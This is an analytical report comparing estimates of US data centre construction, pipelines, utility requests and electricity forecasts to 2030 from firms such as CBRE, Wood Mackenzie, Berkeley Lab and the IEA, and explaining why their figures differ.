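At the end of 2025 the property firm CBRE counted 5.99 GW of data centre capacity under construction in the main US markets, 6% less than a year before. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the US pipeline at 241 GW, up from 93 GW and 40 times CBRE's figure. Both figures could be accurate, because they cover different projects at different stages.

### From 241 GW to 6 GW

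Most of the gap comes from the stage at which a project starts to count. According to Hertz-Shargel's *Reality bytes*, Wood Mackenzie includes any project with disclosure, permitting, construction or commissioning activity since January 2023. One of its stages is a zoning application, when the developer may not own the land. Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* puts 33% of the 241 GW, or about 80 GW, under "active development", which seems to cover more than construction.

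JLL counted construction alone, and its figures lead most of the way to CBRE's.

1. Keep only projects under construction. JLL found more than 35 GW in North America at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).
2. Remove the buildings that hyperscale operators put up for themselves. They made up 40% of JLL's total, which leaves 21 GW of leased capacity.
3. Remove the sites outside the established hubs. JLL put 64% of US capacity under construction there, which leaves about 7.6 GW if leased projects follow the same pattern.

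CBRE's 5.99 GW covers leased space in the seven main markets it tracked during the pandemic, plus Hillsboro in Oregon. JLL probably draws the boundaries of its hubs differently, which could explain the remaining 1.6 GW difference. It could also arise if JLL's figure included power for cooling, since dividing that figure by the usual factor of 1.3 would give 5.8 GW. However, property firms normally quote the power that tenants lease.

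JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025), which covers only colocation, put the construction pipeline at 8 GW in the middle of that year. Most of the difference between this figure and the 35 GW of six months later comes from adding operators' own buildings and sites in other places, so the two figures do not show that construction quadrupled.

The trends can also run in opposite directions because capacity under construction falls whenever developers finish more than they start. CBRE reports that supply in its main markets grew 36% in 2025 to 9,432 MW, so about 2,500 MW opened. The amount under construction fell by 356 MW, so developers started roughly 2,140 MW. Most of the announcements that enlarged Wood Mackenzie's pipeline were for places outside those markets, particularly in the South and Southwest, and new developers accounted for 39% of the pipeline.

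### The other trackers on the same scale

Other firms' totals for late 2025 fall between the two. *The Data Center Project Pipeline* (Dillard and Leslie, 2026) introduced a monthly tracker run by the investment bank Bernstein. In December 2025 the tracker showed 42.1 GW under construction and a pipeline of 226 GW, according to a summary by 鲍. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports that capacity under construction doubled in a year to 58 GW, which implies about 29 GW in autumn 2025.

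| Source | Figure | Projects covered | Power measure | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRE | 6.0 GW | Leased space, eight main US markets | Probably IT | Under construction | End of 2025 |
| BloombergNEF | 15.9 GW | United States | IT | Under construction | September 2025 |
| Cleanview | about 29 GW | United States, including operators' own | Probably facility | Foundation laid, building by building | Autumn 2025 |
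| JLL | over 35 GW | North America, leased and operators' own | Unclear | Under construction | End of 2025 |
| Dillard and Leslie | 42 GW | North America | Unclear | Under construction | December 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 241 GW | United States | Unclear | Any activity since 2023 | End of 2025 |
| Synergy | 770 sites | Hyperscale operators, worldwide | None | Planned or under construction | Autumn 2025 |

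BloombergNEF's 15.9 GW of IT capacity is about 21 GW of facility power at the usual ratio, which is still only half of Bernstein's figure. Different dates cannot explain the whole gap. The two probably also count campuses differently. In autumn 2024 Crusoe had started two buildings at Abilene with a combined peak demand of about 294 MW, on a campus planned for nearly 1.2 GW. A tracker that counts the whole campus once any work begins would record about four times as much construction as one that dates each building. BloombergNEF may also have missed some starts, since Arnold thought that late reporting explained a dip in its latest quarter.

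The worldwide figures differ in the same way. BloombergNEF's total for September 2025 was 23.1 GW, while MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) gave more than 47 GW two months later. If North America has 74% of the world's construction, as in BloombergNEF's regional split, JLL's 35 GW for North America implies 47 GW worldwide, which is close to MSCI's figure. The trackers therefore disagree more about what counts as construction than about where it is happening.

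Synergy's total is not comparable with any of them because it is not in megawatts and the company has sometimes added older sites late. Including "committed" capacity can also make an estimate much larger. S&P Global cites an industry report that put US capacity "under construction or committed" at 48 GW in early 2025, three times what BloombergNEF found under construction six months later.

Trackers disagree even on the number of data centres in the United States. LandGate's *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counts 6,561 projects, including 3,045 that are not yet operating and may never open. Cleanview, another tracker, lists 4,649 data centres on 1,567 campuses, so its total would fall by two-thirds if it counted campuses instead. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Construction Tracker*, which relies on building permits and public records, has 2,241 sites.

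### How errors spread

Wood Mackenzie announced in early 2026 that developers had added 25 GW to the "funnel" in the fourth quarter of 2025, half as much as in the third. The trade magazine T&D World correctly reported this as an addition to the development pipeline. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) wrongly described it as construction, stating that "U.S. data center construction added 25 gigawatts" in the quarter.

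The claim in the Construction Owners article cannot be right, because developers started 11.7 GW in the busiest quarter Cleanview has recorded, and CBRE's main markets had 6 GW under way in total. The article credits the original story to a Utility Dive reporter, so the mistake may have entered before Construction Owners rewrote it. Wood Mackenzie's headline was also misleading, because "newly added capacity" sounds like finished buildings.

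Business Report, summarising a Bloomberg story, similarly wrote that US data centre construction slowed in 2025 for the first time since 2020, citing CBRE's 5.99 GW without mentioning that it covered only the main markets. Bernstein's tracker shows construction in North America almost doubling between April and December of that year, from 21.3 to 42.1 GW. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) treats the CBRE and Wood Mackenzie numbers as signs of one slowdown, although CBRE's covers building work in a few cities and Wood Mackenzie's covers new plans across the country.

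The decline in CBRE's markets had already ended by the time these stories appeared. GlobeSt (2025) gives CBRE's figure for mid-2025 as 5,242 MW, so the amount under construction had been rising for six months by the end of the year. In August 2026, CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) reported a record 7,481 MW. Together with the growth in supply, that implies construction started on about 3 GW in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The same release misstates total supply as "10.9 megawatts", but the inventories it lists for the eight markets add up to 10,903 MW.

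The halving that Wood Mackenzie reported also shrank with later data. Connelly (2026), in *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*, reports that developers added 36 GW in the first quarter of 2026, 19% less than in the previous quarter. This implies about 44 GW for the fourth quarter of 2025, not 25 GW. The fall would then be about 10% from the 49 GW that the Uptime Institute gives for the third quarter. The third-quarter figure has also changed, since pv magazine's *Big Tech turns to solar and storage to bypass grid bottlenecks* (2026) put it at 45 GW, and further revisions could make the decline larger again.

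Wood Mackenzie's pipeline total grew by more than the new projects added to it. It rose by 90 GW in three months, from 241 GW at the end of 2025 to 331 GW. New projects account for 36 GW of the increase and a revision to the fourth-quarter figure for about 19 GW. The other 35 GW must be older projects that analysts found late or that developers enlarged. Some of the growth in any pipeline total comes from analysts learning about existing projects.

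Estimates can also differ because a tracker changes its method. In summer 2026 Cleanview began to track individual buildings, and its list now averages three per campus. Construction Dive found that the number of planned and operating projects in Cleanview's data nearly tripled between March and August, and the switch alone could explain most of that increase.

### Requests to utilities

The largest numbers come from utilities. Reuters Plus' *Welcome to the biggest power build-out since WWII* puts the combined data centre applications they have received at over 1,000 GW, more than the country's peak demand.

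One project can appear in these totals several times. Suppose a company wants a single 500 MW campus as soon as possible and asks four utilities in different states how quickly they could connect it. Each utility records 500 MW, so the four queues hold 2,000 MW, of which at most 500 MW will be built. Two developers hoping to attract that company as a tenant may also file requests for the same demand. Utilities would struggle to spot the duplicates because developers often apply through shell companies. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions that Meta has used the name Wildcat LLC.

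Other requests are speculative. A landowner with a gas pipeline nearby can ask a utility for a gigawatt of power before finding a tenant or a lender, then sell the site for more if the utility agrees. New Mexico's pipeline of proposed projects grew quickly in late 2025 because of one such request, according to Hertz-Shargel.

Signed agreements are better evidence. Utilities had construction or electricity supply agreements for 183 GW at the end of 2025 and 195 GW three months later. Wood Mackenzie equates the first figure with 22% of 2025 US peak load and the second with 26%, which implies two different peaks for the same year, so even these figures need checking. Its *US data center pipeline* (2026) also gives 303 GW of "high confidence" commitments, a wider category. Connelly classes 86% of the commitments in ERCOT's area as speculative or in early-stage study, but only some of those in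 the mid-Atlantic region.

Utilities and regulators are requiring larger financial commitments for a place in the queue. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt for contracts signed from January 2027, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). A 500 MW request could then tie up $750 million, which few speculators can afford. Similar rules already apply in states that together have more than half of planned US capacity. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes other filters, such as proof that a project is mature enough to proceed, and finds no evidence so far that Texas's plan to study requests in batches has helped. If the deposits work, queues will shrink even while construction grows, so comparing queue totals across those years would wrongly suggest that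 construction had collapsed.

### How many announced projects get built

Nobody has followed a complete set of projects announced during the AI boom through to completion or cancellation, because most are due to open in 2027 or later. The evidence from 2026 consists of analysts' judgements, counts of stalled projects and a few well-documented failures.

Ben Hertz-Shargel of Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2026) that many projects outside the third of the pipeline then under active development would never be built. That share has since risen to 63% of a 434 GW pipeline. By Wood Mackenzie's figures, capacity under active development therefore rose from about 80 GW at the end of 2025 to 273 GW by autumn 2026. Developers started only 38 GW in the year to autumn, so most of the increase must be projects that moved into permitting or similar early work, or that analysts reclassified, which makes the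 percentage a poor guide to how much will open.

Rystad Energy, a consultancy, directly estimates how much of the announced US capacity will be built. The figures for 2027–2028 are its total for 2027–2030 minus its total for 2029–2030.

| Planned opening | Announced | Expected by Rystad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 109 GW | 72 GW | 66% |
| 2029–2030 | 191 GW | 49 GW | 26% |
| All four years | 300 GW | 121 GW | 40% |

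The share falls for later years because fewer of those projects have broken ground. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is under construction or has a roof. The split between the periods is rough because some projects will slip from one into the other. Rystad's analysts expect slow construction to push nearly a third of the 2027–2028 capacity, more than 20 GW, past its planned year.

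They think political pauses matter much less. Texas's environmental regulator resumed its data centre reviews on 17 November, two weeks after Governor Abbott lost the election, though ERCOT's pause on approving large connections continues. If the incoming governor imposes a new pause until rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad expects it to delay about 3 GW.

Developers' inexperience is another reason for doubt. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) found that 52 of the 100 largest US projects belong to companies that have never built a data centre, and those 52 account for 87 GW. The median developer was planning a project 8.7 times as large as its biggest completed one, compared with 2.1 times in early 2015.

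Developers other than the four biggest cloud companies take an average of 5.7 years to start construction and another 2.7 years to build, compared with 3 and 2.3 years for the big four. A newcomer that announced a campus in 2025 for opening in 2028 would have to move nearly three times as fast as the average developer outside the big four. BloombergNEF says inexperience may not lead to cancellations, and the gap in construction time is small, so projects that break ground have much better prospects.

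Bernstein has the clearest count of failures. According to 鲍's summary, the capacity Bernstein labels "stranded", presumably meaning stalled, rose from 0.9 GW in April 2025 to 32.4 GW a year later. Closer monitoring may explain some of that rise. Bernstein also calculated that, at the pace of the previous 12 months, builders would need ten years to work through the pipeline.

Project Matador in Amarillo, Texas, shows how misleading a single announcement can be. Its developer, Fermi America, plans 11 GW, which is more than developers started building across the whole United States in the summer quarter of 2026. MSCI called it the largest planned data centre in the country. Fermi America said on its website in April 2026 that the first stage of construction was complete, but satellite images examined by Cleanview showed no vertical construction on any data centre building and no progress from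 one month to the next.

Spending plans are just as concentrated in uncertain projects. Reuters Plus reports that eight early-stage mega-projects account for $460 billion of the roughly $1 trillion in planned spending that Wood Mackenzie tracks. Industrial Info Resources' *As Data Center Construction Plans Soar* puts planned spending in North America at more than $5 trillion. Including Canada and Mexico can't account for a fivefold gap, which probably reflects differences in what each firm counts, such as chips and power plants, and in how readily it accepts developers' claims.

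### What official statistics leave out

The US Census Bureau measures construction spending in dollars and does not publish capacity in megawatts. World Construction Network (2026) gives the bureau's annual totals as $9.9 billion in 2021, $31.1 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025.

Those dollars do not convert reliably into capacity. MSCI valued the 47 GW under construction worldwide at about $550 billion on completion, or $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, $41 billion would pay for 3.5 GW, about a third of the roughly 11 GW that SynMax's sample implies for 2025. MSCI's value includes land and the developer's profit, so construction costs less, but even at half the price the money would cover only 7 GW. Spending is also spread over several years, and the survey may miss some equipment that owners buy themselves.

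Official electricity data are also hard to use. The US Energy Information Administration publishes electricity sales by broad classes of customer, so most data centres are counted in a commercial total with shops, schools and offices. In the European Union, rules the European Commission adopted in 2024 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use each year, but only aggregated results are public.

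Even Berkeley Lab's estimate, the closest thing to an official US figure, depends on commercial data. It uses shipment figures from IDC, along with data from S&P Global and Omdia, another market-research firm.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Each kind of source is good for some purposes, so the last column rates them only as evidence of how much data centre capacity exists or is being built.

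| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses | Evidence of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcements | Plans, and sometimes the site and tenant | Financing, power and whether work will start | Weak |
| Utility queues | Where developers want power | Duplicates and speculation | Weak |
| Permits | Number of buildings, size of backup generators | Changes of plan, opening dates | Fair |
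| Broker surveys | Leasing, vacancy and rents in main markets | Operators' own buildings, remote sites | Strong within their scope |
| Chip and server shipments | National computing equipment and, with assumptions, its electricity use | Location, and chips in storage | Fair |
| Satellite images | Foundations, roofs and cooling equipment | Refitted buildings, and whether computers are on | Strong |
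| Metered electricity | Actual use | Spare capacity and future plans | Strongest, but rarely public |

Permits are more useful than their rating suggests, because they reveal projects that companies want to hide. Cleanview's researchers found 312 pages about Stargate Abilene in a Texas permit database, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center. Three people spent most of a summer compiling the firm's first list of just over 500 projects from permit files, company websites, investor filings and local news.

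Shipment figures are uncertain. Analysts calculate them by dividing estimated revenue from accelerator sales by a modelled average price, as Smith and colleagues explain. Makers of custom chips seldom reveal how many each customer bought. In recent editions of its data, IDC cut the number of accelerators it forecasts for 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

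Satellite images can show whether a foundation exists, which a press release cannot. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to track land clearing and roof construction. Power is harder to estimate from images, and Epoch AI's estimates of it can be wrong by a factor of 1.4.

The best estimates come from meter readings, as ERCOT showed when it compared the load of new Texas data centres with the load they had requested. Operators and utilities hold these readings but seldom publish them by site.

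Many of these estimates are sold commercially. Wood Mackenzie charges $5,990 for a quarterly data file, and IDC, BloombergNEF, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis also sell theirs. The public usually sees a press release with a few totals and cannot check which projects they include. Epoch AI publishes its site data and method for free. CBRE and JLL give away summaries of their surveys but earn fees from leasing, so they benefit from reporting that space is scarce, though such reports may well be accurate. The Wood Mackenzie material under the Reuters name is sponsored content, and according to a notice on the page, Reuters journalists had no part in it.

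### Where independent estimates agree

Estimates of past electricity use differ much less than pipeline estimates do. Smith and colleagues compared figures from sources including the power industry's research institute EPRI, Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group. The sources broadly agree that US data centres used 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and 150 to 200 TWh by 2023. Berkeley Lab's estimates fall within both ranges.

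This is good evidence that use nearly doubled or more than doubled, but the growth rate is less certain. A rise from 80 to 150 TWh in six years is 11% a year, while a rise from 60 to 200 TWh is 22%. The estimates may also share some inputs, since only a few firms sell data on server shipments.

Comparing electricity use with building capacity is a better test, because the two sources share little data. Berkeley Lab starts from server sales and projects that data centres will use 302 TWh in 2026, an average draw of about 34 GW. Cleanview starts from permits and satellite images, and counted 55 GW of operating capacity in July and 65 GW in November. The projected draw is 62% of the July figure and 53% of the November one, close to the 58% of facility power that a typical site draws on average. The percentages should have been far lower if Cleanview had counted many data centres that were not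 running, or if Berkeley Lab had missed a large share of the servers.

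## Forecasts of capacity to 2030 and their record

Forecasts of how much electricity US data centres will use in 2030 run from about 390 to 840 TWh, compared with a projected 302 TWh in 2026. The low end implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026, the pace of the mid-2010s, and the high end implies 29%. Berkeley Lab's central projection of 649 TWh implies 21%. The forecasts differ partly because they start from different evidence.

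### Chips, sites, utilities and demand

Berkeley Lab and the IEA calculate future electricity use from market-research forecasts of server and AI chip shipments. Those forecasts are based on buyers' orders for only the first six months to two years, and on analysts' estimates after that. The method also assumes that buyers will have the space and power to run the machines. Berkeley Lab does not model shortages of grid power or changes in regulation, while the IEA lowers its forecast to allow for bottlenecks.

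Synergy Research Group and Epoch AI base their forecasts on sites they have identified. This method works best for the next two years or so, because a campus due in 2028 has usually broken ground by now. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. Few sites due in 2030 have reached that stage, so a forecast based on known sites tends to show growth slowing after a few years, whether or not it will.

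The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, combines utilities' forecasts of the peak demand they will have to meet. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW in ten years. The 2022 edition projected 55 GW, the 2023 edition 80 GW and the 2024 edition 132 GW. New data centres account for most of the latest increase, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

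Each utility decides how many of its customers' requests to count, so speculative projects can get into NERC's total. The figures also go out of date quickly. The assessment released in January 2026 uses projections compiled in mid-2025 (Power Magazine, *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*). In Texas, the queue of large customers asking for a connection grew from 130 GW in April 2025 to more than 230 GW in January 2026 (IEA, 2026).

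Utilities probably expect more data centres than Berkeley Lab does. When Smith and colleagues subtracted their projection for data centres from NERC's forecast of total US electricity use, the remainder grew by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. Factories and electric vehicles could explain some of that growth, but much of the rest is more likely to come from data centres that Berkeley Lab does not expect.

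Consultancies and banks often forecast capacity by estimating how much computing people and firms will want, then how much power it will take. These forecasts depend on how fast AI use spreads and how much energy each task needs, and both are changing quickly. The IEA says energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but some newer uses, such as AI agents, need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

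McKinsey's 2024 forecast for the United States is close to Berkeley Lab's, according to Smith and colleagues. EPRI's February 2026 scenarios range from roughly 390 to 800 TWh. Rystad Energy, whose estimate is higher than most, expects 121 GW of announced US capacity to open from 2027 to 2030, about as much as the IEA expects the whole world to add by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

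### Berkeley Lab's projection for 2030

Smith and colleagues published their projection in June 2026, using shipment data available in late 2025. It has five main steps.

1. Count the chips. Shipments of AI accelerators rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. The number of accelerated servers shipped each year rises from 1.5 million to 4.4 million.
2. Add up the shipments over five years, the assumed average life of an AI server. The country then has nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030, compared with 4.2 million in 2024.
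3. Estimate how busy they are. Training AI models takes about a fifth of AI servers' power in 2030 and keeps a server 80% busy. Inference (answering users' requests) takes the rest and keeps a server 20% busy. The average is 32%.
4. Estimate how much power they draw. A busy server draws 70% of its rated power and an idle one 20%, so the average is 0.32 × 70% + 0.68 × 20%, or about 36%.
5. Add conventional servers, storage, networks and cooling.

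AI servers use 55% of the 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh, which works out at roughly 2.1 kW per server. Conventional servers use about 68 TWh, slightly more than in 2023. Storage, networks, cooling and electrical losses account for the other 224 TWh.

In the projection, electricity use reaches 464 TWh in 2028. Growth would slow from 29% in 2026 to about 24% a year from 2026 to 2028 and 18% a year from 2028 to 2030. The annual increase would still grow, from 68 TWh in 2026 to about 92 TWh a year at the end of the decade.

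The next table shows the effect of changing one of the study's assumptions at a time. In the last column, capacity is calculated at 50% utilisation, except in the inference scenario, where the equipment is the same as in the central case.

| Scenario | What changes | Electricity use in 2030 | Interconnection capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | – | 649 TWh | 148 GW |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer AI accelerators shipped | 578 TWh | 132 GW |
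| More custom chips | 15% more chips such as Google's TPU | 664 TWh | 152 GW |
| Shorter life | AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh | 135 GW |
| Busier inference servers | 30% busy instead of 20%, and idle at 30% of rated power instead of 20% | 782 TWh | 148 GW |
| All low assumptions | – | 521 TWh | – |
| All high assumptions | – | 843 TWh | – |

Shipping 15% fewer accelerators cuts the total by only 11%, because conventional servers and storage stay the same.

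A shorter chip life also reduces electricity use in the study, which keeps shipments fixed and so adds none to replace machines sooner, on the grounds that buyers already allow for how long their machines will last. If the machines last four years, about 16 million are running at any time instead of nearly 19 million. The number of AI servers falls by about 15% but total electricity use by only 9%, partly because the oldest machines draw the least power.

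Inference makes the biggest difference. With the higher assumptions, AI servers are busy 40% of the time on average. They draw 70% of their rated power when busy and 30% when idle, which averages 46%. That is 28% more than in the central case and raises the national total by 21%.

Hardly any public data exist on how much power idle AI servers draw in commercial use. Industry experts told the team that they could draw as much as 50% of rated power, because operators keep machines ready to answer quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed the original 20% figure, but did not know whether customers change the settings. If the share is 50% and everything else in the central case stays the same, US data centres would use roughly 900 TWh in 2030, which is above the published range.

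The scenarios differ less in capacity than in electricity use. No scenario assumes more GPUs than the central case, and the one with the most equipment needs only 4 GW more capacity. The highest electricity forecasts therefore come mostly from heavier use of the same machines. If chipmakers sell many more GPUs than IDC forecast in late 2025, US capacity could exceed every scenario in the table.

### Why the IEA's figure was so much lower

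In April 2025 the IEA projected that US data centre electricity use would rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 430 TWh. That is a third below Berkeley Lab's figure. Nearly all of the gap comes from different growth projections, since the IEA's percentage implies about 185 TWh in 2024 and Berkeley Lab estimates 192 TWh.

Both projections use shipment forecasts, but the IEA published its projection more than a year earlier. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future shipments. For a rough comparison, the IEA's 2026 report gives the agency's expectation that the world will add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. Berkeley Lab's 4.4 million servers, at an average rating of about 6 kW, come to roughly 26 GW a year in the United States alone.

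Berkeley Lab's figure is probably somewhat too high for the United States because it assumes, as the lab's estimate for 2024 did, that every custom AI chip in the world goes to an American site. Google also rents out its TPUs in places such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. The IEA assumes that shortages will hold back construction.

The IEA has updated its worldwide forecast for 2030 twice, and the figure has changed little. In April 2025 it was 945 TWh. The April 2026 report kept it at about 950 TWh, even though large technology companies had announced a 75% increase in capital expenditure for the year. The IEA reasoned that shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections would offset the extra spending. In November 2026 its *World Energy Outlook* raised the figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By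 2030* (2026).

Even if the whole 55 TWh increase in the IEA's forecast since 2025 were in the United States, the agency's US figure would now be about 480 TWh, a quarter below Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If US data centres use 649 TWh in 2030 and the world uses 1,000 TWh, the rest of the world uses 351 TWh, compared with the roughly 520 TWh the IEA projected in 2025. Adding that 520 TWh to Berkeley Lab's US figure gives a worldwide total of nearly 1,170 TWh.

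The IEA's electricity and capacity figures are at least consistent with each other. TechRadar reports that the IEA puts worldwide data centre capacity at 120 GW now and 240 GW by 2030. The IEA's electricity figure of 1,000 TWh a year equals an average draw of 114 GW, or 48% of the 2030 capacity, which is close to the 50% that Berkeley Lab assumes.

### Synergy's successive forecasts

Synergy Research Group has shortened its forecast of how long hyperscale capacity will take to double. The doubling times in the first two rows are calculated by treating "almost threefold" as 2.9 times.

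| Release | What it covers | Forecast | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Hyperscale, worldwide | Almost threefold in six years | 3.9 years |
| January 2025 | Hyperscale, worldwide | Almost threefold by 2030 | 3.3 to 4 years |
| Data to end of 2025 | Hyperscale, worldwide | Double in three years, more than threefold by 2031 | 3 years |
| July 2026 | All US data centres | Double in three years | 3 years |
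| July 2026 | US sites that hyperscale operators own | Double within two years | 2 years |

The January 2025 range depends on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. Only the first three rows cover the same thing, and across them the doubling time falls from almost four years to three. The two-year figure is for the fastest-growing part of the fastest-growing large market, so it exaggerates the change.

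Synergy's latest forecast is that worldwide hyperscale capacity will double in the three years to the end of 2028, which requires average growth of 26% a year. Capacity grew faster than that in the year to August 2026, by 36%. If it grows by 36% in 2026 as a whole, growth of 21% a year in 2027 and 2028 would be enough to complete the doubling.

The Synergy Research Group forecast for 2031 shows the weakness of relying on known sites. If capacity doubles from its 2025 level by the end of 2028, it would need to grow only 14 to 22% a year after that to reach three times that level by 2031. Synergy forecasts "more than" a threefold increase, so growth could be faster, and the slowdown may only mean that companies have not yet chosen all their sites for 2030.

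Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) gives a US pipeline of around 45 GW of IT power across 74 companies. Building all of it would roughly double US capacity, since Cleanview counted 55 GW of operating capacity in the same month, or about 42 GW of IT power at the usual ratio. Berkeley Lab's central projection, which is based on shipments instead of sites, implies that US data centre electricity use will grow 1.8-fold from 2026 to 2029. The two methods share little data, so it is encouraging that their growth estimates differ by only about 10%.

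### The record since 2023

In 1999 and 2007, forecasters overestimated how much electricity data centres would use, and in 2016 they underestimated it. Forecasts made since ChatGPT's release mostly cover years still to come, so the evidence about them so far consists largely of forecasters' revisions.

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected that US data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The 2026 update projects 464 TWh, near the middle of that range. But its estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the earlier report's range for that year. Electricity use would have to grow by 25% a year from 2024 to reach 464 TWh in 2028.

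The 2028 projection appears to have changed less than the assumptions behind it. IDC cut its forecast of chip numbers for 2030 by as much as half, which lowered the projection, as did a new assumption about how busy inference servers are. Other changes raised it, including more power per chip, the addition of custom chips, and a 20% higher forecast of total server shipments in 2028. The middle of the range could be right, but the team reached it partly because large revisions in opposite directions cancelled out.

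Counting chips has become a poor way to forecast capacity because chips differ so much in size. A Blackwell GPU at Abilene needs about 1.8 kW of server power, compared with about 1.3 kW for an H100, so halving the number of chips while moving from H100s to Blackwells would cut power by about 30%, not 50%. IDC now forecasts high-end GPUs as the equivalent number of Nvidia B300s (a Blackwell model), based on how much silicon each chip contains. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonable because a chip's power use rises with the area of its silicon. IDC forecast fewer chips but higher revenue, so the lower chip count did not reflect weaker demand.

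Worldwide data centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projections. One year is a weak test of a forecast based on shipments, because buyers had already ordered many of the servers when the IEA published the forecast.

**Aschenbrenner's timetable.** In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest forecasts. His essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series on the future of AI, extrapolated the roughly threefold annual growth in computing used to train AI models. He assumed that a cluster needs about 1 kW for each H100-equivalent, and called the results rough back-of-the-envelope calculations. The table compares them with the largest sites in Epoch AI's data, whose figures are for IT power.

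| Year | Forecast computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Forecast power | Largest site, actual or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 and 139 MW (September 2024) |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million and 1.2 GW (November 2026) |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Most computing: Hyperion, 4.1 million; most power: Fairwater Wisconsin, 2.3 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | – |

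The forecast for 2026 was very accurate. Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents around the middle of the year. Its facility power of 1.5 to 1.7 GW works out to 1.0 to 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, close to the figure assumed in the forecast.

The forecast of a 10 GW site in 2028 looks much too high. Such a site would probably be under construction already, and the largest campus Epoch AI knows of would have 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power. If the largest site's IT power kept doubling every ten months, as Epoch AI found it had since mid-2024, it would reach about 7 GW by the end of 2028, or roughly 9 GW with cooling, which is closer to the forecast. But the list of planned sites is better evidence for 2028 than the trend, since nobody can finish a multi-gigawatt campus without first clearing a lot of land.

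Aschenbrenner's computing forecast is closer than his power forecast because computing per watt is improving faster than he expected. Hyperion should have 41% of the computing capacity he forecast for 2028 with about a fifth of the power. At Hyperion's efficiency, the 10 million H100-equivalents he forecast would need about 4 GW of IT power.

His forecasts for the whole industry follow the same pattern. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. Five companies are forecast to spend $755 billion that year, though not all of it on AI. For 2030 he forecast $8 trillion in a single year, twice what the IEA expects the world to invest in data centres over the whole period to 2030. He also expected AI to use as much electricity as the US produces by then, about 4,250 TWh a year. The IEA projects 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres worldwide, about a ninth as much.

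### What could change the path

**Chips.** Memory is currently the tightest constraint. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts it cites estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until the end of 2027.

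The limit of 25 GW a year is close to what builders are preparing for. The 45 GW of IT power in Synergy's US pipeline, together with construction elsewhere, could house two years of AI servers at that rate. A new memory factory takes about two years to build, so the shortage could ease before 2030. War is a further risk. Fighting in the Middle East in 2026 damaged helium plants in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories need the gas for cooling.

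The IEA estimates waits of two to three years for transformers, about five years for gas turbines, and five to ten years for a grid connection in many places. Developers can build their own gas plants, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Berkeley Lab's central projection implies about 79 GW of new US interconnection capacity between 2026 and 2030, so even the top of the IEA's range would cover about a third of it. On-site plants are also expensive, because a data centre that relies on them needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand.

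**Finance.** The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. Investment in data centres would have to average nearly $800 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with $565 billion in 2025. The big technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly with cash generated by their businesses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 forecast that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

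Data Center Watch counted 20 US projects worth $98 billion that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, and the number of projects had more than tripled by early 2026. John Dinsdale of Synergy says power shortages and local opposition are "crimping many new plans", but he expects developers to find ways around them. The state pauses would reduce openings in 2029 and 2030 more than in 2027.

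### Will growth continue or stall?

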